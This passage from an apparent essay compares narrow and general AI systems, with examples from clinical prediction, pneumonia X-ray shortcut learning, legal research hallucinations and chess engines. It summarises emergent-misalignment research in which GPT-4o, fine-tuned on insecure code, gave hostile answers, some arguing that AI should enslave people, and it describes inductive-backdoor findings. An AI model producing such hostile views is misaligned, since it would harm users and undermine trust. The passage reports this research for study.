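*Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks than locally trained machine learning models* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with gradient-boosted trees, a standard method that combines many small decision rules learned from tables of data. The trees were better at predicting patients' outcomes from hospital records. Their probabilities were also better calibrated, meaning that outcomes they rated 20% likely happened closer to 20% of the time, which matters because doctors depend on such figures to decide which patients need attention.

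The trees were trained locally, on thousands of earlier patients with known outcomes, while the language models were given a record in a prompt with at most a few examples. The study therefore shows that training on local data beats prompting a general model, but a general model trained on the same records might have done better. *ClinicalBench* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this, because some of its language models received such training and still did not beat the traditional methods. Neither study tested the leading models of 2026, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

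Narrow training on hospital data carries its own risk. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of the NIH images did. A network could identify an image's source almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right.

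The researchers measured accuracy by the chance that the classifier scores a random image with pneumonia higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The classifier scored 0.93 on new images from the same two sources but 0.82 on images from a third, in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other source would have scored 0.86 without using any information about the lungs.

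The link between hospital and disease was real in the training data, but a patient's hospital does not show whether that patient is ill. This is a spurious generalisation, like the rule about loan applications dated on a Monday. The classifier had one task, one kind of input and one kind of output, and none of these prevented the mistake. It also produced no written reasoning that a doctor could inspect. The researchers discovered the problem by testing the classifier at another hospital, which is also a good test for the trees that predict patients' outcomes.

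### A narrow subject does not make a narrow system

A company can restrict a general model to one subject without structuring its reasoning. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2025) tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which retrieve legal documents and have a language model write an answer from them. The study used about 200 legal questions, and the researchers checked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without access to the legal databases.

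Restricting the tools to law and having them retrieve documents therefore probably helped, but many errors remained. In one example, a tool answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" test, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. The test appears in decades of legal writing on abortion, so the association is easy to make, and retrieving documents does not help if many are out of date. Nothing in the system checked whether the cited rule was still law. The tools date from 2024, and current versions may well do better.

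Training a general model on a narrow task does not make it a narrow system. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it responds to coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, about 20% of the time on a selected set. Some answers argued that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o did not behave this way.

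A control experiment makes it unlikely that insecure code alone was responsible. When the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model did not give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Without that stated purpose, the model had apparently learned something about the character of the person giving the answers that applied far beyond programming.

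*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley, Cocola and colleagues, 2025) found a similar spread from training that contained nothing harmful. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to use old-fashioned names for birds. The model then often answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example by naming the telegraph as a recent invention. As in the games with hidden rules, the examples fit more than one rule. They fit "use old names for birds", but also "answer as someone from that period would", and the training favoured a rule much broader than the task required.

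These effects require a model that can already do many things. DeepMind's chess transformer could learn a bad rule about chess, but it outputs only scores for moves, so the rule could not affect answers about telegraphs. The range of a system's outputs therefore limits how far a spurious rule can spread.

### Which part of a narrow system helps?

A narrow system usually combines a limited subject, fixed inputs and outputs, search, a verifier and specialised training data. The closest comparisons vary widely in how far they separate these features.

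Search is the easiest to isolate. Ruoss and colleagues rated the chess systems AlphaZero and Leela using each engine's value network alone, then with search added. Searching 400 simulated lines of play per move raised AlphaZero's rating from 1992 to 2470 and Leela's from 2418 to 2858. An increase of that size means winning more than 90% of the points against the version without search. Search is not essential for strong play, though, because the Leela network in Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison plays at a very high level without it.

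Queen gives some evidence that specialised knowledge helps. At an early stage of training, it had a chess rating of 1782. A version trained without the chess network, which received the position as a written list of pieces, lost all 32 of its games. A version that kept the network but skipped the training in how to read it also lost every game. The language model therefore needed both the network and practice in using it.

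The knowledge improved Queen's moves more than its explanations. On 1,000 chess puzzles, Queen's first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But its explanations scored 2.76 out of 5 for their use of chess concepts, while Sol's scored 3.61. Sol was the judge, so its own score may be too high. Bhaskar and colleagues accept that Queen's explanations can mention tactical ideas that are not on the board, and that repeated training on its own explanations can spread these errors. A good move can therefore come with a false explanation, because attaching an expert system to a language model does not ensure that the text describes how the expert system reached its answer.

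The evidence on fixed outputs is indirect. *ChessArena* (2025) found that language models choose worse moves when the prompt does not list the legal ones. But a model can ignore a list in its prompt, while an engine's move generator makes any other output impossible. The legal tools provide even less evidence about the effect of a limited subject, because they differ from GPT-4 in both their restricted field and their access to documents.

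None of these comparisons isolates the effect of a verifier. AlphaProof had Lean and the 2025 Olympiad models did not, but they also differed in size, training, time allowed and the problems they faced. A clean test would give one model the same problems and the same amount of computation, with and without a verifier that rejects bad steps. It would count confident wrong answers separately from unsolved problems, because a verifier could prevent many wrong answers without helping the model solve more problems, and scores alone would not show this.
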